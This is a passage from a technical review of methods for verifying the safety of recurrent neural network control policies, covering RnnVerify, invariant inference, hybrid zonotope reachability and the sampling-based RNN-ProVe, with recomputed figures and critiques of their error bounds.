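where x is an input between −3 and 3 and m is the neuron's previous value, which starts at 0. The question is whether v can reach 16 within five steps. It can't, because each step adds at most 3 and the total is at most 15. Unrolling would need five copies of the network to show this.

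Jacoby and colleagues use one copy, which they call a snapshot. They turn m into an ordinary input, add another input t for the step number, and require m ≤ 3(t − 1). At t = 5 this allows m up to 12, so v is at most 15 and the query is UNSAT. One query covers all five steps because t can be any value from 1 to 5.

The bound on m must be proved separately, with another query on the same copy. At t = 1 the memory is 0, so the bound holds. For the inductive step, the verifier assumes m ≤ 3(t − 1) and searches for an input that makes v greater than 3t. No such input exists, because 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t.

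Their tool, RnnVerify, tries bounds of the form α(t − 1) and adjusts the slope α:

- With α = 2, the bound is false, because an input of 3 at the first step already gives v = 3. The tool raises α.
- With α = 4, the bound is true but lets m reach 16 at t = 5. The snapshot then returns v = 19, which no run produces, and the tool lowers α.

Any slope of at least 3 and less than 3.25 completes the proof. When a layer has several memory units, the bound on each depends on the bounds on the others, so changing one slope can invalidate the other bounds. In that case, RnnVerify uses a mixed-integer solver to choose all the slopes in the layer together.

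### Results on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on networks that identify a speaker from a voice recording. These networks are not policies, because their outputs don't affect their next inputs. In each query, they repeated a fixed input at every step, allowed each number to change by up to 0.01, and checked whether the second-ranked speaker could score higher than the top-ranked one at the last step.

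On one small network, both RnnVerify and the unrolling tool RNSVerify proved every query. At 180 steps, RnnVerify needed 2.5 seconds and RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. On six larger networks of about 220 neurons, RnnVerify answered 2,850 queries with a median time of 5.4 seconds. It proved 1,919 of them (67%) and left 931 undecided. The proofs became rarer with more memory units and longer inputs:

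| Memory units | Proved of 25, 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 (two layers) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Most of the 220 neurons are in layers without memory. The pendulum policy that Akintunde and colleagues unrolled had 16 recurrent units, twice as many as the largest network here, on which the method almost stopped working after two steps.

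### Why loose bounds bring back spurious violations

A snapshot query is an unconstrained start within a smaller range, so its counterexamples may be spurious too.

The form of the bound is one cause of spurious violations. For h' = 0.5h + o, the best slope RnnVerify could find is α = 1, because the first observation can take h from 0 to 1. The bound before the fourth step is then 3, which permits a new value of 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5. This is a spurious violation if the limit is 2.1, and the gap between the bound and the real values widens with every further step. A constant bound such as h ≤ 2 would solve this example for runs of any length. Jacoby and colleagues also attribute their undecided queries to bounds that grow with t while the neurons' values usually don't. Their approach permits other forms, but RnnVerify uses only bounds proportional to t − 1.

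Bounding each memory unit separately can prevent verification of a safe policy, even when every bound is exact. Suppose one unit stores the latest observation o, which ranges from 0 to 1, another stores 1 − o, and the policy fails if both exceed 0.6. This can't happen because the units always sum to 1, but the tightest separate bounds still allow the pair (1, 1). Marzari and Marchesini object to intervals for this reason. Adding the relation between the units to the invariant, here one linear equation, solves the problem.

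### When the agent's actions change what it sees

An agent's invariant has to cover the environment as well as memory. Hosseini and Lomuscio proposed the first algorithm for proving that a recurrent agent keeps its environment within a set C of acceptable states for an unlimited time. They use C as the environment's part of the invariant. For the memory part, they build a set of values for each layer, working back from the output layer, and add the initial hidden state. They then compute every action the agent could take from any state in C with any memory in these sets, and check that none leads out of C.

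They write that it is easy to show that this covers every action the agent can take. However, the printed algorithm doesn't check that the observations possible in C keep the hidden state inside its set. Without that check, the hidden state could leave the set, and the conclusion would fail. The paper is a three-page abstract, so a fuller version of the method may include the check.

Treating environment and memory separately also makes the check fail for some safe agents. It fails for the first section's queue, which shuts off arrivals, because the check also allows a length of 4 with a previous reading of 0. Proving this queue safe requires a set of pairs that links length to previous reading.

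Hosseini and colleagues define their invariants as sets of such pairs. They allow several agents, partial observation, and environments that can move to any of several next states. The environment's steps, the observations, the policies and the starting sets must each be describable by finitely many linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". ReLU networks meet this condition, but the sines and cosines in the simulated physics do not, so Hosseini and colleagues replace them with piecewise linear approximations.

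If a proof uses an approximation with a small error at each step, the invariant needs some slack for the proof to hold for the real system. The interval from 0 to 2 has none, because 2 leads to exactly 2. Values in the interval from 0 to 2.1 lead to at most 2.05, so that interval remains invariant with an error of up to 0.05 at each step.

### Why no algorithm can settle every case

Verification over all possible policies is undecidable, as the first section noted. Hosseini and colleagues prove that it remains undecidable for a fixed policy if runs have no time limit. They rely on earlier proofs that recurrent networks with exact arithmetic can simulate any computer program, since a number with unlimited digits can serve as the program's storage. In their construction, the environment returns the agent's action as its next observation, and the problem is to decide whether one output ever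 exceeds a given constant between 0 and 1. An algorithm that could always decide this could also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

The problem is decidable over a fixed number of steps, because it reduces to a finite set of linear constraints. An exhaustive search would also end in principle, because computers store numbers with finitely many digits, but 32 hidden units of 32 bits each have 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, too many to search.

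### Three procedures for unlimited runs

Hosseini and colleagues therefore use three procedures, each of which can answer some questions and may return "unknown":

| Procedure | "Always good" | "Eventually good" |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded paths: check every run for k steps | can refute | can prove |
| Lasso: find a run that returns to an earlier state without becoming good | no answer | can refute |
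| Inductive invariant | can prove | can refute |

The lasso search extends whiRL's search for loops in Aurora. Here the environment and the hidden state must both repeat exactly, which a fading memory may never do. If every observation is 1 in the example above, h climbs towards 2 forever without repeating, so no lasso refutes the claim that h eventually exceeds 2.1. The invariant that h stays between 0 and 2 does refute it.

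The lasso algorithm as printed can also report loops that don't exist. At each step it computes the set of states that runs can reach without becoming good, and it reports a lasso when the sets for two different steps overlap, even if different runs produced the shared state. Suppose an episode begins one or two steps from a goal and every step brings the agent one step closer. Distance 1 is in the set at the start and in the set one step later, so the algorithm reports a lasso, although every run reaches the goal within two steps. A correct query would require the same run to be in the shared state at both times. This error can't occur with a single starting state and a deterministic environment.

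The algorithm searches for invariants in two ways. One search begins with the starting states and keeps adding the states reachable in one more step until there are no new ones. The other begins with every environment state and hidden state in range and applies the step repeatedly until all remaining states are good. Because the algorithm also checks the real runs step by step, the second search amounts to the warm-up rule for hidden states.

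The two searches succeed on different kinds of memory. For the earlier update h' = 0.5h + o, with a range of 0 to 10 and a limit of 2.1, growing from the start never finishes because every step raises the maximum a little. Shrinking from the full range works because h is at most 2.0625 after seven steps. For the network from the previous section whose single memory value can never rise, growing from 0 finishes after one step, but shrinking fails because a starting value of 5 can persist forever.

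Both searches fail if the limit in the first example is exactly 2. The expanding set never stops growing and the shrinking one always extends slightly above 2, although the interval from 0 to 2 proves that the limit holds. RnnVerify, which guesses a form for the bound and then tests it, could find that interval if the form allowed constant bounds.

### The experiments

In Cart Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. Hosseini and colleagues asked whether the pole's angle always stays at or below a limit while the cart stays within 1 unit of the centre. They used limits of π/40, π/30, π/20 and π/10 (4.5 to 18 degrees), a search depth of nine steps and a timeout of 10,000 seconds. As printed, the property limits the tilt in only one direction.

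A policy with one layer of 16 recurrent units violated all four limits, and each search took under three seconds. A policy with two layers of 16 satisfied all four, in 5 to 12 seconds each. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, the search found an invariant at π/40 (4.5 degrees) in 41 seconds but timed out at π/30 and π/10. The π/40 invariant also proves the wider limits, because a pole that stays below 4.5 degrees stays below them too. The timeouts are still odd, since the invariant came from the growing search, which doesn't depend on the limit.

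The starting set is the weakest part of these results. Hosseini and colleagues describe a cart at the centre with an upright pole, but don't give the speeds or the hidden states. From rest, one push can't tilt the pole by 9 degrees in one short step, yet the smallest policy violated the π/20 (9-degree) limit at the first step. They also credit one proof to the shrinking search, which succeeds only if every allowed state ends up within the limits. They allow cart positions up to 4.8, and nine steps in the standard simulation last less than a fifth of a second, too short for a cart to get from there to within 1 unit of the centre. The sets or the motion in the experiments must therefore differ from the description. The code, which the researchers promise to release, would show which sets the proofs cover.

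The second experiment tested whether a pendulum eventually comes within ε of its full height. Three policies and four values of ε from 0.15 to 0.01 gave twelve queries, each with a search depth of 20 steps. Simple bounds on each variable settled none of the queries, so all needed the exact integer encoding. For ε = 0.15, the search on a policy with 20 recurrent units stopped at step 19 after 2,156 seconds, and the search on a policy with two layers of ten units stopped at step 18 after 8,626 seconds. The search on the two-layer policy timed out for the three smaller values of ε. The pendulum's starting position is uncertain, so any refutation by lasso depends on whether the software links the two visits to the shared state.

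### A 2026 method that keeps hidden states linked

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes*, model the environment as a second recurrent network connected to the controller and compute exactly which states the pair can reach after a fixed number of steps. A hybrid zonotope describes a set through linear equations over continuous variables and variables that are either −1 or 1. Each hidden state's description keeps its starting state's equations, so two hidden values can occur together only if the same starting state produces both. This rules out impossible pairs such as (1, 1) in the example with o and 1 − o.

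The method also works backwards, from an unsafe set to the starting states that lead there. It doesn't unroll the network, but at each step the description gains a binary variable for every ReLU unit that could be either active or inactive, so it grows with the length of the run. The user can cap the number of these variables, in which case the units with the greatest potential error stay exact and the others get a looser, triangular description. Proofs remain valid under the cap, but alarms may be false. Zhang and Xu illustrate the cap on a network with ten hidden units after five steps.

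They criticise invariant inference because its errors accumulate and can leave it without an answer. Their own method avoids this by fixing the number of steps, so it proves nothing about unlimited runs. Marzari and Marchesini object more broadly that computing reachable sets for recurrent policies assumes complete knowledge of how the environment behaves. They instead estimate the possible hidden states from sampled runs.

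### Memory met in the middle of an episode

A hidden state that arises in mid-episode is covered if the run leading to it began in the starting set and stayed within the method's time limit. The methods differ in what they start from and how far they reach:

| Method | Memory at the start | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Jacoby and colleagues | zeros | up to a chosen number of steps |
| Hosseini and Lomuscio | a given initial hidden state | unlimited |
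| Hosseini and colleagues | any set described by linear inequalities, paired with every starting state of the environment | unlimited for invariants |
| Zhang and Xu | zeros, in both controller and environment model | fixed number of steps |

An invariant also covers a run that resumes from saved memory, or a test that begins halfway through a task, if the invariant contains the starting pair of environment state and memory. For h' = 0.5h + o, resuming from any h between 0 and 2 is safe. Resuming from h = 3 is unsafe, and a single faulty reading of o = 2 could produce that value from h = 2. A window would drop the faulty reading after H steps, whereas h can stay above the 2.1 limit for up to three more steps after reaching 3.

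Restarting the controller is riskier. If the software crashes and resets the memory to zero while the environment keeps running, the resulting pair of environment state and memory may lie outside an invariant that began at reset. In the queue with the shut-off, a restart at length 4 sets the previous reading to 0, and the queue can then grow to 5. When Hosseini and Lomuscio's check succeeds, it covers such restarts, because it pairs every acceptable environment state with the initial hidden state. It fails for this queue, and a restart can produce the pair that makes it fail.

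## Estimating which hidden states can occur in grid navigation

For a trained recurrent network, an inductive invariant can be hard to find or too loose to prove anything. Marzari and Marchesini's 2026 method, RNN-ProVe, instead uses recorded runs to learn which hidden states can occur, then estimates how often the policy acts wrongly in them.

RNN-ProVe estimates what percentage of possible hidden states lead to a wrong action, instead of checking whether any hidden state from a real history makes the policy act wrongly on a given observation.

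The main test is a square grid of 4, 8 or 16 cells a side. The agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right one without moving into an obstacle. Obstacles fill about a fifth of the cells, and at each step the agent observes only the cells next to it. The policies use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent layer with learned gates that control how much of the old hidden state it keeps at each step. The GRU has 4, 8 or 12 hidden units, depending on the grid.

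The observation shows any obstacle that the next move could hit, so a policy could meet this requirement without memory. A violation means that the hidden state influenced the agent's move more than the observation did.

### Why a box holds so many impossible states

Separate intervals for the hidden units form a box, and impossible states can fill much of it. In the previous section's example, two units store o and 1 − o, and the policy fails if both exceed 0.6. If a program draws pairs uniformly from the box, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of them cause failures, although none of these failures can occur.

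Intervals can also grow when the true value does not. In the small network from Hosseini and colleagues, the memory value can never rise. Interval arithmetic treats the added and subtracted terms as independent, so its upper limit on the memory rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 over three steps, while the true value stays at 0.

There is some evidence that possible hidden states get their structure from the belief, which is the probability of each environment state given the history. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate future reward, as Marzari and Marchesini did for the grid. During training, the hidden states became increasingly correlated with the belief. The correlation grew for the parts of the environment state that matter to the task and faded for the rest. A vector drawn at random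 from the box need not correspond to any belief that a history could justify.

### Counting bad hidden states is hard

Marzari and Marchesini show that computing the exact share of bad hidden states is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist when each solution is easy to check.

The argument builds on Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. They count the inputs on which an ordinary network violates a property, and they start from 3-SAT, the problem of making a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". Every variable becomes a network input of 0 or 1, and the negation of x becomes 1 − x. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

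1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if any term is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output adds up the clauses, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the whole formula is true. If that output counts as the violation, each violating input matches one way of making the formula true, and counting the first means counting the second.

Marzari and Marchesini extend this to recurrent policies by fixing the observation, running a single step and treating the hidden state as the input, which leaves an ordinary network. Their proof is a sketch, and it moves from counting points to measuring volume, although single points have no volume. Adding a first layer that rounds almost every input to 0 or 1 would close this gap, because each assignment would then correspond to a region of equal volume.

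The construction counts bad hidden states in the whole range, whether or not they can occur, so counting them is hard even without determining which ones can occur. Marzari and colleagues likewise note in their July 2026 survey that exact counting would remain intractable even with a perfect test of which histories are feasible.

Even on ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact counter of Marzari, Corsi and colleagues took more than three hours with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours with five. But the hardness result applies to exact counting on worst-case networks. Random sampling can estimate a share to within one percentage point, and the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the number of hidden units.

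### Record, classify, sample

RNN-ProVe works in four steps:

1. While the policy trains, record each environment state together with the network's hidden state at that moment. The training encourages varied behaviour, so the records include clumsy routes as well as good ones.
2. Train a classifier, a small network with two layers of 64 units, to label a pair of environment state and hidden state as possible or impossible. A fifth of the data is held back to measure its errors.
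3. For an environment state of interest, draw hidden states at random from their range and keep the ones that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each accepted hidden state, with the observation that belongs to the environment state, and count the wrong actions.

The classifier receives the environment state as well as the observation, so it can reject a hidden state that is possible in one corridor but not in another that looks the same. An interval around each hidden unit can't make this distinction.

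The records contain only pairs that occurred, but training a classifier also requires examples of impossible pairs, and a pair that never occurred may still be possible. The network's weights also change during training, so the recorded hidden states go out of date, as R2D2's saved ones did. Records from early training can therefore lead the classifier to accept hidden states that the finished policy never produces. Feeding the recorded observations through the final network would replace the outdated hidden states and take little compute.

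### How many of the violations were impossible

Marzari and Marchesini trained ten policies per grid and compared RNN-ProVe with uniform sampling, which draws hidden states from the whole range and keeps them all, equivalent to sampling from an unconstrained start. Both methods drew a million hidden states.

They also built a slower baseline from *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), a method that bounds a recurrent network's output between two linear functions. The baseline tests which hidden states are possible, then computes the bad share without sampling.

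| Grid | Hidden units | Wrong actions, uniform sampling | Wrong actions, RNN-ProVe | Wrong actions, baseline | States accepted out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.44% | 127,359 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 13.01% | 110,293 |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | timed out | 127,015 |

These figures give a rough estimate of how many violations from an unconstrained start are spurious. On the smallest grid, uniform sampling found about 238,700 wrong actions, while the accepted hidden states contained about 1,800 (1.42% of 127,359). If the classifier is right, more than 99% of the violations could not happen. The same calculation gives about 93% for the middle grid and 98% for the largest. These percentages are approximate because the table contains averages over ten policies, but they suggest that a single counterexample from an unconstrained hidden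 state is weak evidence of a real violation on these tasks.

Marzari and Marchesini could use an exact test of which hidden states are possible only on the 4 × 4 grid. There the baseline gave 1.44% with the exact test and 1.43% with the learned classifier, which is good evidence for the classifier on a network with four hidden units. On the 8 × 8 grid, the baseline used the same learned classifier as RNN-ProVe, so the match between 13.01% and 13.37% checks the sampling but not the classifier's accuracy.

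The baseline took 223 seconds on the smallest grid and 1,051 seconds on the middle one, and it reached its 45-minute limit on the largest. RNN-ProVe took about 0.02 seconds on each grid. That time can only cover the sampling, because training the classifier took 1,000 passes over the recorded data.

The 13% on the middle grid is surprisingly high for policies that performed well in training. A map of the 8 × 8 grid shows that the violations cluster in particular cells near obstacles. They don't show up in the average reward, probably because the policies rarely encounter the histories that cause them.

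### Two agents and one box

In the second task, two agents must push a large box to a goal, and the box moves only if both push at once. Each agent sees only the cell in front of it. The requirement is that both choose to push when they stand in front of the box. With a million samples, RNN-ProVe reported violations in 1.18% of cases on a 10 × 10 grid, where the policies had 16 hidden units, and in 1.73% on a 20 × 20 grid, where they had 32. Marzari and Marchesini give no uniform-sampling or baseline figures for this task, so the share of spurious violations is unknown.

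With two agents there are two hidden states, and each may be possible on its own even if the two cannot occur together. The survey by Marzari and colleagues says the team violates a joint requirement if at least one agent has a feasible hidden state that makes it break the requirement, and notes that the agents can then be checked separately. This is correct for the yes-or-no question about the box, because one agent failing to push is enough. But separate checks don't determine the percentage of cases in which the pair fails. If each agent fails in 1% of its possible hidden states, the pair may fail in 1% to 2% of cases, depending on how often the failures coincide.

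Separate checks would also mislead when a violation requires wrong actions from two agents. Suppose two robots at a narrow door collide only if both go ahead. Each may go ahead after some histories, but there may be no run in which both have such histories. The survey leaves open when checking each agent alone is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

### The error bound

RNN-ProVe reports its percentage with a margin of error ε and a probability δ that the margin fails. The margin has three parts:

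ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver,

where ê is the classifier's error rate on the held-back data, ε_clf allows for measuring that rate on a limited sample, and ε_ver allows for the limited number of accepted hidden states. Both allowances come from Hoeffding's inequality. If N independent draws each give a yes or a no, the observed share of yeses differs from the true share by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). The number of accepted hidden states must therefore be at least

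N ≥ ln(2/δ_ver) / (2ε_ver²),

and the same formula, with the classifier's allowances, gives the number M of held-back examples.

Marzari and Marchesini work through an example with ε = 5% and 99.9% confidence. The classifier errs on 1% of examples, which leaves 2% for each of the two allowances, and each gets half of δ, or 0.0005. They print ln(2000) in the numerator and report 10,362. The printed numerator is a slip. It should be ln(4000), because 2/0.0005 is 4,000. Dividing ln(4000) by 0.0008 gives 10,368, close to their answer, whereas ln(2000) would give only 9,501. They put the total at twice this number of queries, but N counts only accepted hidden states. At the acceptance rate of the 4 × 4 grid, 10,368 accepted states take about 81,000 draws.

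The published margins can also be recomputed. For the 4 × 4 grid, 127,359 accepted states at 99% confidence give ε_ver = 0.485%. Twice that plus the classifier's error of 0.03% is 1.0%, the published figure. The same calculation matches the other published margins to within about a hundredth of a percentage point if M always equals N. But M, the number of held-back examples, depends on the recorded play and should not grow when more hidden states are drawn later. Unless the held-back set had about 127,000 examples, the published margin for the 4 × 4 grid is too small.

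### What the accepted share measures

The theorem behind these margins compares the estimate with the share of the whole range's volume that bad hidden states fill. RNN-ProVe instead measures the share of accepted hidden states that are bad. On the 8 × 8 grid, the classifier accepted 11% of the range, and 13.37% of that was bad, so hidden states that are both possible and bad fill about 1.5% of the range. The two quantities differ by almost 12 percentage points, while the published margin is 1.05.

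The theorem makes sense if its "whole range" means the set of possible hidden states. The classifier's mistakes then matter more when the accepted set is small. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of hidden states drawn from the range and accepts a share a, the result can be off by as much as e/a when all the mistakes fall among the accepted states. Taking the published error rates at face value, the result could be off by up to 0.24 percentage points on the 4 × 4 grid. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier errs on 1.64% of examples and accepts 12.7%, so the result could be off by up to 13 points. Marzari and Marchesini give a margin of 2.61 for that grid. The measured violation rate there is only 0.79%, so every violation found could come from a hidden state that the classifier accepted by mistake.

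Even e/a relies on the published error rate, which was measured on held-out records. The draws come from the whole range, where most vectors are nothing like the recorded ones, so a classifier that is 99.97% accurate on recorded examples may do much worse on them. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes independent examples, but hidden states from consecutive steps of one episode are closely related.

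The acceptance rates suggest that this is a real concern. The grid has finitely many observations, so there are finitely many histories of any given length, and the hidden states they produce are isolated points with no volume. The classifier accepts a region around those points. That region fills 11% to 13% of the range whether there are 4, 8 or 12 units, although one would expect its share to shrink as units are added. In 12 dimensions, a box that spans about 84% of every unit's range fills 12.7% of the volume. Either the recorded hidden states are spread very widely, or the classifier accepts many states that no run comes near.

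Marzari and Marchesini suggest reading the percentage as the likelihood that an agent misbehaves when it reaches a state from an arbitrary feasible history. This reading weights every accepted hidden state equally, but in real runs an agent reaches some of them more often than others. Suppose an agent almost always enters a cell from above, and the hidden states of that route fill 1% of the accepted region. A policy that fails on exactly those states scores 1% but crashes nearly every time. The percentage can also overstate the risk, which may explain the 13% on the 8 × 8 grid.

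A simpler estimate would avoid most of these problems: run the finished policy many times, with some random moves mixed in, and count the wrong actions in each cell. Every violation found would be real, and the rate would reflect how often the histories come up. This method would cover only the hidden states that occur in the runs, whereas the classifier can interpolate between them. The paper's comparison doesn't include this method, so it is unclear how much the classifier adds.

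### Histories that training never produced

A classifier trained on recorded play tends to reject hidden states that are missing from the recordings. If the software restarts halfway across the grid, for example, it may reset the hidden state to zeros. In training, zeros occurred only in the top left corner, so the classifier would probably reject them anywhere else, and the verifier would miss a wrong move made after the restart. A query from an unconstrained start would include that case. The same problem arises when an agent starts from a new corner or its sensor briefly reports an obstacle that isn't there. Held-back data can't reveal the gap because they come from the same runs.

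Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their certificates depend on how well training covers the feasible histories, and consider this unavoidable for a method that learns from data. On the 4 × 4 grid, where they could compare with the exact test, coverage was good. Larger grids have far more histories, and no such comparison exists for them.

About 237,000 of the million hidden states drawn for the 4 × 4 grid led to wrong actions and are missing from the accepted set. Most of them surely cannot occur. But if a restart or a faulty sensor can produce one of them, the 1.42% figure doesn't include it.

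A low measured violation rate does not prove that violations are absent, even if the classifier is perfect. If none of 127,359 accepted hidden states led to a wrong action, the true rate is below about 1 in 27,000 at 99% confidence. A fleet of robots making a million such decisions a day could still make up to about 36 wrong ones, if its histories were distributed like the samples. Marzari and Marchesini note that very rare violations need very large samples, since halving the margin takes four times the sample size.

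### Probabilistic and worst-case answers

Marzari and colleagues argue in the survey that most verification of recurrent networks checks whether small changes to a fixed sequence of inputs can change the output, which is of little help for a policy whose uncertainty lies in its own memory. They also criticise finite controllers and reachability analysis for strong modelling assumptions and poor scaling, and call for methods that analyse feasible histories and give probabilistic guarantees where worst-case analysis is intractable. Two of the survey's three authors developed RNN-ProVe, which closely fits that description.

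They argue for percentages partly on usefulness and partly on speed. If a yes-or-no verifier returns one counterexample for each of two policies, it doesn't help a designer choose between them, but violation rates of 1% and 13% do. A map of where the violations lie also shows the designer where to train further or add a rule that blocks the move. On speed, the survey compares ways of finding the whole region of inputs that lead to a bad action, for memoryless policies. The exact method took 6,352 seconds on a vertical collision-avoidance network. A sampling method called RF-ProVe found 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. But PREMAP, which the table lists with no error, found 90.8% in 12.8 seconds, so giving up certainty saved only about 12 seconds on this problem.

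Worst-case answers matter most when a single failure is unacceptable or when someone is looking for one. An attacker who can influence the agent's history will steer it towards the bad hidden states, however little volume they fill. A proof can also take less time than an estimate. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues estimated how often each ACAS Xu network violates property 2. For network 3.3, sampling took about four hours and put the rate between 0% and 2.54%. The verifier Alpha-Beta-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that this network never violates the property, although the same paper lists it among the 34 that do.

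That query had five inputs with known ranges. The comparable query for a hidden state covers the whole range of values, and on these grids it would return a violation almost immediately, most likely at a hidden state that cannot occur. The classifier can then help sort the counterexamples by whether their hidden states can occur. If the query returns UNSAT instead, there is no need to know which hidden states can occur.

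*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) presents a method that decides, without sampling, whether a neural policy's probability of unsafe behaviour stays below a chosen limit. Repeating the procedure gives lower and upper bounds on that probability. In the paper's experiments, the bounds were non-trivial where existing probabilistic model checkers proved ineffective. The method needs a model of how likely each event in the environment is, whereas RNN-ProVe needs only recorded play.
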